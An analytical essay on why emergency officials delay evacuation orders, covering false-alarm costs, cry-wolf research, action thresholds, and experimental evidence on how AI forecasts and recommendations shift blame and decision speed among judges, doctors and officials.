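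The other problem is selection, because inquiries follow disasters and therefore examine officials who waited and were wrong. Kerr County's officials could have slept through all eight earlier warnings without anyone investigating. If they had cleared the riverside at every warning, roughly eight of the nine evacuations would have looked needless. That might still have been the right policy, since one disaster in nine warnings is a risk of about 11%, above the 5% threshold in the invented example of the town below the gorge. But nine warnings are far too few to establish the real risk, and moving campers at night is also dangerous.

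Looking only at cases that led to inquiries can also make a harmless habit look like a cause of delay. Suppose 100 mayors face similar hurricane forecasts and all consult lawyers, then half order an evacuation at once and half wait. If the hurricane strikes in one case in ten, inquiries will examine about five late orders and find lawyers involved in every one. Those five cases can't show that legal worries caused the delay, because the mayors who acted at once consulted lawyers too. To test whether they did, researchers would need to know how often officials who ordered promptly had the same worries, and how often those who waited turned out to be right.

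Waiting may have been the right decision in Houston in 2017, even though disaster followed. As Hurricane Harvey approached, Mayor Sylvester Turner told residents to stay, while the governor of Texas said they should "strongly consider evacuating". NYU Stern's *Hurricane Evacuation Decisions Should Not Rest with Politicians* explains that Turner feared a repeat of 2005, when more than 100 people died in heat and gridlock before Hurricane Rita. Harvey flooded the city, but Dickerson (2017), in *Houston's Mayor Made the Right Call Telling Residents to Stay Put*, still defended the decision, citing the deaths before Rita. Nobody can know how many people would have died on the roads, but counting every late or missing evacuation order as a failure, including Turner's, would ignore those possible deaths.

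Officials who acted and were wrong are also easy to overlook. Parts of Mississippi had evacuated for Hurricane Ivan in 2004 and Hurricane Dennis in 2005, but both storms came ashore further east. Alabama's leaders were criticised for evacuations that turned out to be unnecessary. They responded by practising faster traffic reversals and encouraging counties to define smaller evacuation zones. The governor still pressed local officials to widen the evacuation for Katrina. So blame for a needless order can change how officials carry out evacuations without making them wait to order one.

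*Public evacuation decisions and hurricane track uncertainty* (Regnier, 2008) modelled the paths of Atlantic hurricanes from historical tracks. With typical evacuation times, an official who wants to miss no more than 10% of the hurricanes that strike must accept that at least 76% of evacuations will be needless. The figure reflects forecasts at the time, and better forecasts should lower it. Still, it suggests that an official who waited was often right, and that one who always ordered early would have had to explain many needless evacuations.

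Surveys can reach officials whose decisions never led to an inquiry. Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues (2019), in *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*, gave county emergency managers across the United States hypothetical weather and flood scenarios. The managers' choices depended on how the forecast presented probabilities, whether outcomes appeared as gains or losses, and how much time remained. Even experienced managers took mental shortcuts, much as the public does. This suggests that officials may hesitate for reasons other than blame, including the wording of a forecast. But a manager answering a survey is not under pressure from an angry refinery owner, so the survey cannot show how much fear of blame adds to hesitation in a real emergency.

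## What does a needless or mistaken order cost?

An official who holds back an order may be protecting people from harm the order would cause. The action-threshold model set the cost of a needless evacuation at a twentieth of the loss from a flood, but that figure was invented. Real false alarms and needless evacuations have caused anything from a few minutes of fright to dozens of deaths. They may also make people less likely to heed the next warning.

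### The evacuation before Hurricane Rita

In September 2005, less than four weeks after Katrina, Hurricane Rita crossed the Gulf of Mexico towards Texas. Nearly 3.7 million people left the Texas coast in the largest emergency evacuation in US history. Baker (2017), in *Reflection on Lessons Learned*, attributes more than 100 of the storm's 119 or more deaths to the evacuation. The National Weather Service recorded 49 heat deaths in the Houston area and linked all of them to the evacuation or the return home. The dead included a one-year-old boy and a 91-year-old woman, and many died in vehicles. Another 23 people died in a bus accident south of Dallas. Published counts of the storm's deaths vary, and US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas* lists 107, 111 and 113, among others.

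The evacuation probably saved many lives in Cameron Parish, Louisiana, but around Houston, which escaped the worst of the storm, it probably caused more deaths than it prevented. Rita came ashore just east of the Texas–Louisiana border and destroyed whole communities in Cameron Parish. According to Hakai Magazine's *How Hurricane Katrina Saved Cameron Parish*, nobody was left in the coastal part of the parish when the storm arrived, and only one of the seven deaths directly due to Rita was in Louisiana.

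Officials' orders explain only part of the traffic. Sippel, Beckman and colleagues, who surveyed 120 residents of the Texas coast, attribute the scale of the evacuation to uncertain forecasts and the aftermath of Katrina. Houston had taken in more than 200,000 people from New Orleans, according to Public Health Watch (2026), so its residents had seen what could happen to people who stayed. Many would probably have left whatever officials told them.

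Evacuating a large city is hard to justify because the evacuation itself can kill people. If an evacuation kills 100 people and the chance of a direct hit is 10%, it saves lives on average only if it would prevent more than 1,000 deaths in a direct hit. That may well be true of low-lying coastal districts, but it is much less likely for suburbs 50 miles inland.

### Two alerts that nobody meant to send

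At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. The state's emergency agency was running a drill, and the employee who sent the alert believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The US military's Pacific Command quickly established that there was no missile.

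The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency first told the public on social media that its missile alert was false, 13 minutes after sending it, but took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US communications, investigated, and its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* concludes that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay in correcting it. The FCC's testimony to the Senate, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), describes widespread panic that the late correction made worse.

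Los Angeles County corrected its mistake faster. On 9 January 2025, two days after the Eaton fire started, the county sent an evacuation warning for the Kenneth fire. Staff had marked the right area, but the warning went to the whole county, nearly 10 million people. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), software from Genasys failed to send the map of the area to the federal alert system and didn't notify staff that it was missing. Genasys suspects a network disruption. The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later.

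Over the following days, some phones kept receiving alerts that were no longer active, and officials wrote in messages obtained by ABC News that all their efforts to stop the errors had failed. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that these "echoes" probably came from phone equipment regaining power. Garcia's office instead cites network overload, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. The county stopped using its own system and had the state send its alerts until 30 January, which probably added a step to each alert while fires were still burning.

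In neither case did an official weigh a danger and misjudge it. More caution would not have prevented the Los Angeles error, because the decision to warn people near the Kenneth fire was reasonable and the fault came afterwards. A simple software check could have prevented it, and Genasys has since added a warning that appears when a user is about to alert the entire county. In Hawaii, a correction written in advance could have spared people most of the 38-minute wait.

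### Do people ignore the next warning?

Larry Ingargiola, the Louisiana official who feared "crying wolf" before Katrina, was worried that people might ignore later orders if one proved needless. Most of the research on this risk is about tornadoes, because US forecasters issue many tornado warnings and about three in four are false alarms, a share researchers call the false-alarm ratio.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, adjusting for factors such as tornado strength and warning lead time. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (a fairly ordinary difference between areas), they estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. False alarms and lead time had effects of about the same size. They concluded that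 the weather service could not reduce casualties by issuing more warnings to catch more tornadoes, or by issuing fewer to avoid false alarms.

That is a large effect, but casualty records don't show what people did when the warning came. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents within a month of a tornado warning. They found that the odds of having taken protective action fell by about 2% for each percentage point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio. But the residents had little idea what the ratio was. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten, although most areas had a ratio above 50%.

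It is hard to see how people could react to a rate they don't perceive. False alarms may make people less anxious even if they don't keep count, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect in a survey of 4,162 people in 12 south-eastern states. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a tornado warning. People who *believed* false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. Asked how they would respond after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. When no tornado appeared, people mainly felt relief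 and gratitude.

This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the survey covered few places with reliable warnings for comparison. The average false-alarm ratio in these counties was about 87%, and around 30% of respondents lived where every warning in five years had been false. People may also describe themselves as more diligent than they are. And surveys can't reach anyone who ignored a warning and died, whereas Simmons and Sutter's data include those deaths.

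On balance, false alarms probably do some harm, but one more does little in a place that already gets many warnings. If a county has had 12 tornado warnings, nine of them false, another false alarm raises its false alarm ratio from 75% to 77%. By Trainor and colleagues' estimate, that lowers the odds that a resident acts on the next warning by about 4%. Evacuation orders are much rarer, and leaving home for two days is far more disruptive than spending half an hour in the basement. One needless order might therefore matter more, but we can't estimate how much more from the tornado studies.

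Failing to issue a needed order also damages trust. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ripberger and others, which found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the weather service. An official who waits in order to protect the credibility of the next warning may therefore lose that credibility anyway.

### Alerts that people switch off

People can switch off emergency alerts on their phones. In October 2023 the research organisation RAND surveyed 80,171 Americans just after a national test alert. Risques Infos, a French magazine on risk, reports that 17% had deliberately switched off at least some emergency alerts. The share was under 5% in six states but 29.5% in Texas.

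In The Alerting Authority's podcast episode *Do Alerts Really Work?*, the RAND researchers discuss who switched alerts off. Younger adults did so more often than older ones, and people with subsidised phones did so almost three times as often as others. The researchers stress that these are correlations. They suspect that some people find the alerts burdensome or don't trust them, but the survey did not establish people's reasons.

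For *Opting Out*, Sutton and Wood (2025) interviewed emergency managers and collected written answers from managers and the public to learn why people tire of alerts. People tire of them when they come too often, seem irrelevant or the message is poor. Some then stop paying attention, some complain and some switch the alerts off.

Kilander (2025) reports that some people missed alerts during the Kerr County flood in Texas because they had silenced notifications, had no signal or did not have their phones with them. It is not known how many had switched off alerts because of earlier false alarms. Since some may have, a needless phone alert could do slightly more harm than it appears to. If one in 1,000 of the people who got the Los Angeles alert by mistake had switched off their alerts, about 10,000 people would have lost a source of warning while fires were still burning in the county.

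### One threshold cannot fit every action

The 5% threshold for the invented town below the gorge applied only to evacuating everyone. Officials can take many other actions, and each needs its own threshold because each imposes a different burden and prevents a different loss. The table ranks some common actions, from those that are minor and easy to undo to those that are burdensome and permanent. The ranking is a judgment, based mainly on the burden on each person affected.

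| Action | Cost if the danger does not arrive | Can officials undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Call in staff and put buses on standby | Wages and a lost evening | Yes, at once |
| Send a phone message telling people to stay alert | Some anxiety, and a few people switch off alerts | Mostly, if a correction is ready |
| Close a riverside path or mountain trail | Lost trade and spoilt trips | Yes, within hours |
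| Close schools and offices | A day of teaching or work | They can reopen, but the day is lost |
| Evacuate a few streets | A bad night and some risk on the roads | Partly, since people can go home |
| Evacuate a large city | Crashes, illness and deaths in traffic, and heavy loss of income | Hardly, once the roads are full |
| Empty a nursing home or hospital | Deaths among frail patients | No |

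The case for caution is strongest in the last row. Dosa, Hyer and colleagues (2012), in *To evacuate or shelter in place*, studied nursing home residents in the path of four Gulf hurricanes, including Katrina and Rita. They estimated that evacuation raised a resident's probability of dying within 90 days by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points, compared with staying. If a flood would kill one in five residents who stayed, moving them would save lives on average only when the chance of a flood was above about 14% on the lower estimate, or 27% on the higher one. So at a 5% chance of flooding, a mayor could be right to evacuate the rest of the riverside but leave the nursing home residents where they are for the moment.

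Hospitals face the same choice. *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Evacuations on a Coastal Georgia Hospital* reports that no hospital in the New Orleans area evacuated before Katrina. St. Charles Parish Hospital, 20 miles to the west, did evacuate, moving its sickest patients by ambulance and the rest in school buses that could take wheelchairs. Such an evacuation takes many hours to arrange, which is a reason to start early, but it also requires stronger evidence to justify. These two demands conflict whatever the threshold for evacuating.

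Waiting can be irreversible too. Once the only road out has flooded, the official can no longer order an evacuation. The fact that an order cannot be undone is therefore a reason to delay it only while the official can still give it later.

### How good does the analysis have to be?

An AI forecast can be good enough to justify one action but not another. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested this on volcanoes by running a machine-learning model on past seismic records to see what would have happened if officials had acted on its warnings. At Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the model would have given one correct alarm and 40 false ones. Closing the summit and its trails at every alarm would still have cut losses by about 90%.

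That result depends on the low cost of closing a trail. If 40 needless closures together cost only 10% as much as the loss from the eruption, each one cost about 1/400 of that loss. If each closure had cost ten times as much, the 40 false alarms would have cost as much as the eruption, and acting on the forecast would have gained nothing. A model could therefore be very useful for deciding when to close a path but, with the same accuracy, useless for deciding when to evacuate a town.

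The 90% figure is also a best case. It comes from a single eruption, assumes everyone leaves when told, and uses a threshold chosen in hindsight. Ardid and colleagues recommend that agencies start with a threshold that works under a wide range of cost assumptions and adjust it as they gain experience.

They also suggest ways to limit alarm fatigue without making the model less sensitive. One is to present alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, rather than as predictions that an eruption is coming. Another is to keep an alert in force until the risk has stayed low for several days, so that it doesn't switch on and off with every change in the data. At Whakaari, a volcanic island in New Zealand, a version of this rule would have kept the alert active on 118 of 1,645 days and still given warning of the eruption that killed 22 people in 2019.

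Speed is therefore most useful for the actions at the top of the table, where a weak early signal is enough, and least useful for those at the bottom, unless the AI is also accurate and well calibrated. Events it gives a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time, because an overconfident model could lead officials to evacuate frail patients unnecessarily.

Actions that do little harm if they prove needless can also save time on more disruptive ones. In the gorge town, the evacuation finished 25 minutes too late even with AI. If staff had started preparing as soon as the AI analysis arrived, and this had cut the evacuation time from 120 minutes to 90, everyone would have been out with five minutes to spare, even with the official taking the same two hours over the order.

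## Does AI advice change who is blamed?

Advice from an AI could change how much blame an official expects for a missed or needless order. Suppose an AI recommends clearing the riverside, the mayor waits, and the town floods. The recommendation is on record, so critics can show that the mayor ignored it. A mayor who foresees this should expect a larger share of the blame for a missed order, and so act sooner. The advice also gives the mayor some cover for a needless order, because the AI recommended it.

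Officials can also use bad advice to defend their decisions. If the AI recommends waiting, a mayor who waits can point to the advice after a flood, while one who orders a needless evacuation has to explain why they ignored it.

The action-threshold model gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. An official who bears a tenth of the blame for a missed order acts when the chance of disaster passes 33%. If going against the AI doubles the blame for a mistake and following it halves the blame, a recommendation to evacuate lowers the threshold to 11% and a recommendation to wait raises it to 67%. An AI that hands the decision back to the official leaves the threshold at 33%. The doubling and halving are invented, and real effects could be much smaller or absent.

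Handing the decision back to officials may not remove all the pressure on them, because the AI's forecast is still on record. The legal scholar Harry Surden described a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can cite the score, so Surden thought judges would find it safer to follow the software. A risk score is closer to a forecast than to advice, so a mayor who did not act on a 60% flood forecast would be in much the same position, even if the AI had recommended nothing.

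### Judges who follow or override an algorithm

*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) reports two experiments with a scenario close to Surden's. A judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend either probation, which the judge accepts, or prison, which the judge rejects. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they blamed the judge, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

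The first experiment pooled two representative US samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. Before analysing the data, the researchers registered their prediction that following the algorithm would reduce the judge's blame and overriding the algorithm would increase it. But blame rose slightly in both cases, by about 9% of the scale when the judge followed the algorithm and about 6% when the judge overrode it. These figures did not differ significantly. Across all the versions with advice, the effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations, and they did not change how likely people were to vote for the judge. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had been wrong, but they didn't blame the judge any less.

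The second experiment, with 1,423 people, left out the probation officer. Blame again rose slightly whether the judge followed or overrode the algorithm, but this time chance could explain the differences. So on average, the algorithm's advice did not reduce blame on the judge, and it added little or no blame.

Blame varied more between individual participants. When the judge overrode the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least. When the judge followed it, they blamed the judge about 17% less, though this smaller difference could be due to chance. A mayor whose voters trust the weather service may therefore face more pressure to follow its software than one whose voters don't.

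Others blamed the judge for following the algorithm at all. They thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgment because, as one comment put it, "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view accounts for about two-thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is not very robust.

Officials already get advice from humans, so it also matters whether AI advice changes blame more than human advice does. In the first experiment, participants blamed the judge about equally whether the advice came from the algorithm or the probation officer. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a real but tiny difference. When a decision-maker had followed generous advice, participants gave the adviser an average responsibility score of 37.5 if it was human and 35.0 if it was an AI. The type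 of adviser explained less than half a percent of the variation in scores. Replacing a hydrologist's advice with an AI's would probably not raise or lower a mayor's blame much.

The judge experiments are good evidence about public blame, but they cover only part of the problem. A judge sentences alone and doesn't share the blame, whereas an official on a large committee may bear only a tenth of the blame to begin with, so a recorded recommendation could raise that share much further. Every version of the experiments also ended with a death after a release. Participants never rated a judge who had jailed a harmless person on an algorithm's advice, which would be the counterpart of an official issuing a needless order.

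### Do officials act as if advice protected them?

The blame officials expect may differ from what the public would give them. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, studied Eau Claire County, Wisconsin, where courts use COMPAS, software that estimates how likely an offender is to reoffend. They thought officials might value the score partly because it let them shift blame. In six interviews, officials and lawyers talked about having less uncertainty, but none explicitly mentioned blame. One likened sentencing without the tool to throwing a dart.

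That is weak evidence that blame didn't matter, because the researchers considered the subject sensitive and did not ask about it directly. They acknowledge that people may not have wanted to bring it up. One interviewee also described some pressure to use the tool, saying that judges now ask first whether there is a COMPAS assessment and that a lawyer who says no had "better have a reason".

Officials' actions may be more informative than their accounts of them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges had already been receiving scores that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state kept the same scores but began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk.

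Lenient decisions about these defendants rose by 50% relative to those about high-risk defendants. Some of the rise came because judges were newly required to consider the scores, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, although judges could have learned almost nothing new about them from a score.

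This is the closest real-world test of the difference between an AI that only informs and one that recommends, and the difference was large. Albright attributes it to judges expecting a recommendation's designer to share the blame if they follow it and make a mistake. The data fit that explanation but include no measure of blame. Judges may also learn from a recommendation what the state wants, or use it to save effort on a decision that takes minutes.

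The recommendation moved judges towards release, the riskier choice for their reputations. Everyone can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. If evacuation orders work the same way, a recommendation to evacuate could persuade an official who is afraid of ordering an unnecessary evacuation.

Oddly, Kentucky's judges behaved as if a recommendation protected them from blame, although the public in the experiments gave judges no such protection. The judges may have misread the public, or cared more about colleagues and local newspapers than about the average voter. In either case, an AI's advice could speed up or delay an order even if voters would ignore that advice when deciding whom to blame.

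### Doctors who override an AI

Mock jurors have been harder on doctors who overrode an AI than the public was on judges who did. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people decided lawsuits against a radiologist. In a case where the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved. The share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had overridden it.

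When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants how often its all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. The researchers say that people who know an AI makes mistakes also have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it. If the public knew that a model gave 40 false alarms for every correct one, as at Mount Ontake, an official who ignored its alarm might get similar sympathy.

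The order in which the doctor and the AI examined the scan also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by many of the same researchers, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI found. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if they read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before the AI flagged it, even though they missed the bleed both times. This fits the complaint about judges who seemed to let an algorithm decide for them. An official could likewise assess the danger before seeing the AI's assessment, but in a flash flood there may be no time for both.

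Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, separated the AI's advice from ordinary professional practice. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, in line with an AI's recommendation or against it. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 US adults were:

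| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose, the AI's recommendation raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points. A doctor who rejected an AI's advice to give the standard dose therefore got neither increase. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, a doctor could get only one of the two increases, so the effects nearly cancelled out, and the study found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting the advice.

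The same study included 248 German doctors and 1,358 other German adults. Both groups also thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it, but among the other adults the AI's support made no clear difference to a doctor who gave the nonstandard dose. The US results replicate an experiment with 2,000 adults by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

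In an emergency, the closest equivalent to standard care is the written plan. If an AI recommends an evacuation that the plan already calls for, an official who refuses will find the refusal hard to defend. But an AI is most useful when it detects danger before the river reaches the level at which the plan calls for evacuation, and its advice would then be nonstandard. If people judge officials as they judge doctors, an official could ignore that advice with little extra blame.

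It isn't clear why overriding an AI hurt radiologists so much more than judges. One possible reason is that the radiologist could have seen the bleed on the scan, while the judge had to guess what a person would do in future. If so, blame for ignoring an AI may depend on whether it detected something already there or predicted something that might happen. An official who ignored satellite evidence of a fire already burning above a town would then be blamed more than one who ignored a 30% chance of a flood tomorrow.

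### How responsible does the person in charge feel?

The more an AI narrows an official's options, the less the decision may feel like the official's own. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of these actions available, depending on the participant's group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

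People with only one available action felt clearly less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. Based on the published test statistic, the number of options explained about 36% of the variation in people's ranked answers, a large effect. People with one option did not hold anyone else much more responsible, as ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change and ratings of the AI's responsibility changed only slightly (about 3% of the variation).

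This suggests that an AI could cut a list of six possible evacuations to two and the official would still feel that the decision was their own. An AI that offers a single plan for approval might reduce the official's sense of responsibility, which could make a fearful official quicker to act but less inclined to check the plan. The AI would not necessarily protect the official from others' blame, which the experiment did not measure. The experiment also involved no real crashes, victims or reporters.

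### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this comparison, the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

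One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room did not directly display some of the water levels they needed, and managers had not repaired a recurring pipe fault. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found wider problems in how people ran the plant, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor. Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

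These cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Experiments on automated cars have produced conflicting evidence about it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made mistakes, and another, by Franklin and colleagues, in which people blamed automated drivers more.

A mayor also has far more control than Elish's operators, since the mayor can ignore the AI and order whatever the law allows. Elish's argument fits better when software gives an official one plan and a few minutes to approve it. The official would then answer publicly for a decision that, if the drone experiment is a guide, hardly felt like a choice. An official who expects to be blamed even after following the AI has good reason to spend time checking its plan first.

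Another worry is that with an AI involved nobody will be responsible at all. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". They argue that AI does not make such sinks inevitable, and that where they appear, people have designed the software or the institution badly. They set three conditions for using AI in government:

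- Human lines of accountability must be clear and just for every decision the AI affects.
- People must be able to verify that the system works correctly.
- The AI must not weaken an agency's ability to carry out the law faithfully or to provide long-term stability.

They argue that software cannot take the blame because its operators can reset it or change its goals, so punishment gives it no lasting reason to behave better. They also answer Elish's concern by distinguishing an accountable official, who has real discretion as well as something to lose, from a person in a moral crumple zone, who only has something to lose.

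Officials can fail to take responsibility even when no AI is involved. In Valencia, regional staff received the decisive river reading and assumed that another agency would deal with it. Naming one accountable person could have helped.

Their second condition is harder to meet in an emergency. In Schmitz and Bryson's example, an AI marks the disputed points in two documents, and a person can check its work by reading them. A mayor cannot check a forecast of a 20% chance of flooding that way. Even if the flood came, that would not show whether 20% was right. Experts would have to check the model's record over many forecasts beforehand, and the mayor would have to rely on their work. The framework is also theoretical, and Schmitz and Bryson do not test whether agencies that follow it assign blame more fairly.

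Inquiries might learn from complaints about the software. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that the public's tendency to blame AI is a clue to what went wrong. For example, if people complain that a system would not let them do otherwise, its designers may have taken too much authority away from them. However, an official facing an inquiry has a reason to make that complaint even if it is false.

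Organisations can also use human involvement as a defence. In a lawsuit that Killoran and Park describe, families allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an AI tool to deny patients necessary care. The company says the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If a city's flood software gave bad advice, its supplier could similarly argue that the software was only a guide and that the mayor made the decision.

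### From courts and clinics to a flood

An official can make two kinds of mistake, and these experiments cover only one of them.

| AI's advice | What the official does | What happens | Nearest evidence on blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | Waits | Disaster | Much more blame for radiologists, little or none for judges |
| Wait | Waits | Disaster | Slightly less blame for radiologists, slightly more or no change for judges |
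| Evacuate | Evacuates | No disaster | None of these studies |
| Wait | Evacuates | No disaster | None of these studies |
| Options only | Either | Either | None of these studies |

The gap in the third row is probably the most important one for an official who fears blame. If an AI's recommendation reduced the blame for a needless evacuation, it would weaken one of the main reasons to wait. In the model, halving that blame lowers the threshold of an official with a tenth of the blame share from 33% to 20%. The last row matters for any AI that hands the decision back to the official. Such an AI plausibly leaves the official with neither protection from blame nor pressure, but none of these experiments tested that prediction.

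Courts and clinics sometimes decide quickly. Kentucky's judges set bail in minutes, and the drone overseers had seven seconds. But the people who assigned blame in these experiments were not judging someone who had to decide in a hurry. Tacconelli and colleagues name time pressure as one reason their results might not apply elsewhere. People may forgive an official who had ten minutes and no way to check the AI. They may also think the official should have followed the AI because there was so little time.

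Each scenario also had only one victim, whereas a flood or wildfire can kill dozens or hundreds of people. After that many deaths, the public might be less willing to accept an AI's advice as an excuse for waiting, and more outraged at an official who ignored a correct warning.

Participants also read a short, neutral account of who advised what, whereas political opponents dispute those facts for years after a real disaster. A timestamped AI recommendation would be harder to dispute than someone's memory of a phone call, so it might put more pressure on an official than these experiments suggest. Opponents could still argue about whether the official saw it, or whether anyone should have trusted the software.

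Researchers could test much of this fairly cheaply. They could describe a flood forecast and vary the AI's role (it recommends evacuating, recommends waiting, lists options or is absent), whether the official orders an evacuation, and whether the flood comes. With 200 people reading each of the 16 versions, the experiment would need 3,200 participants, not many more than the 2,765 in the first judge experiment. A second group should consist of mayors and emergency managers, who would say how much blame they expected before learning whether the flood came.

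## Do officials decide more slowly when AI does not recommend an action?

No known published study has compared how long officials take to decide on a real emergency order with and without an AI's recommendation. In the closest experiments, recommendations made no detectable difference to doctors' speed, while pilots decided faster when they had a recommendation together with continuous information. But doctors and pilots can't easily put off a decision, so neither experiment shows whether an official without a recommendation would delay.

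### Doctors against the clock

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other trained staff from six US hospital systems. Each worked through 12 simulated emergencies taken from the records of badly injured children. For each child, they decided whether to give a blood transfusion and whether to call for brain surgery. The researchers picked cases in which at least one of these decisions was close. Participants heard a description of the child's condition for about 90 seconds, then had 30 more seconds to answer.

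In three cases, participants had no AI. In three others, a display collected the findings as they came in and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each treatment once the voice stopped. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors, and made a quarter of the recommendations wrong. They analysed 816 decisions, excluding one participant whose videos had failed.

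| Comparison | Odds of a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Information only, against no AI | 1.26 times as high (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 times as high (1.21 to 2.70) |
| Information and recommendation, against information only | 1.44 times as high (0.96 to 2.14) |

Only the second result is statistically clear. Recommendations with information beat having no AI, but the experiment did not establish that they beat information alone. That second comparison is the one that matters for an AI that leaves the decision to officials without recommending an action.

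Mastrianni and colleagues found no difference between the three conditions in how long participants took to reach a first or final answer. But this was a weak test of whether advice saves time, because the advice came late. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing the physical examination findings. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were meant to include a recommendation, they moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

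The advice also probably doesn't explain all of the gain in accuracy. Participants did about as well when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. In the cases with recommendations, the answers they settled on before the advice appeared were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% in the cases with information only, even though the two displays worked the same way until then. Part of this gap arises because answers that people corrected after seeing the advice were not counted as early answers. But there were only 16 such corrections, so chance or some difference between the cases probably explains the rest.

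Participants disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried that going against the AI could make colleagues distrust them or get them into legal trouble. Physicians interviewed beforehand were especially concerned about this if the hospital kept a record of the advice. A junior surgeon expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency. But one physician found a label such as "medium risk" unhelpful on its own and wanted to know, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

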